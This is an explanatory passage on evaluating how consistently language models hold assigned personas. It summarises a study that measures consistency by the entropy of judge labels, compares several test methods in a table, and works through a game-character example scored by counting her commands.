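In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open-weight models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted, and GPT-4o labelled the persona that each text expressed. They measured consistency by the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. If nine texts out of ten are labelled happy and one sad, the entropy is 0.47. A text with no clear sign of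 either counts as half of each.

Models expressed their assigned personas much more consistently in surveys, essays and posts than in chat. In chat, the traits a model had been told to have were not significantly more consistent than traits nobody had mentioned. Much of this was because the assigned traits didn't come up. A question about music gives a socialist little reason to bring up economics, and leaving it out isn't out of character. The result still shows that a good survey score is a poor guide to how visible a persona will be in conversation.

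Part of the apparent consistency came from the models' defaults. They tended to sound happy, conscientious and agreeable unless a persona or a stereotype led them to sound otherwise. In one model, every occupation except the economist sounded extroverted. A model that was told to be sad but always sounded happy would have an entropy of 0, so Reusens and colleagues report the direction of the labels separately. Careless and antagonistic personas were among the hardest for the models to express.

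They found that posts are consistent, whereas GPT-4o scored poorly for low-trait personas in the posts that Shin and colleagues studied. Both results are possible because a close-minded persona that writes open-minded posts every time has low entropy and an atomic accuracy close to 0. Differences between the models may also have contributed to the difference in results. A tester should run the same tasks without a persona, because a trait that appears equally often with and without one isn't evidence that the persona had any effect.

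### What each method requires and repairs

| Method | What the tester has to supply | Does a judge score the result? | Weakness of identification that it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a decision | Situations, and an agreed decision for each character | No | The topic or setting gives the speaker away |
| Scoring each sentence | A scale for the trait or commitment | Yes | One telltale phrase outweighs the rest of the reply |
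| Checking each line | A description, and questions about beliefs | Yes | Later lines contradict the character or each other |
| Checking knowledge | Questions that the character can't answer | Yes | The voice is right but the knowledge is impossible |
| Comparing self-report with choices | A questionnaire, and actions with fixed scores | No | The voice identifies the character whatever it decides |
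| Repeating a persona across tasks | Several tasks that could reveal the same trait | Yes, except in surveys | The persona appears only when a question invites it |

The methods without a judge limit the role-player to a list of options, so testing its free responses requires a judge. Checking a sentence against a stated commitment is a narrower task than identifying the speaker, and the prompt can tell the judge to ignore the voice. The judge may not follow that instruction, but the tester can check this with the same crossed replies used to find out what an identification judge relies on.

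Some tests let the role-player speak freely and can still be scored without a judge. If Tarrant is a character in a game, the role-player can talk to the merchant however it likes, but must then issue a command either to cast off or to stay moored. A program can count how often she sails in fog early and late in the conversation. The commands don't reveal her reasons, but changing the situation can help the tester infer them. If she refuses to sail while the harbour master is watching but sails once he has gone home, the program can record the difference without interpreting what she says.

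None of these counts would show whether Tarrant had started to talk like Edmund Vane. A developer who cares about Tarrant's voice still needs an identification test or a style rating, and should report that score separately from the results on Tarrant's decisions.
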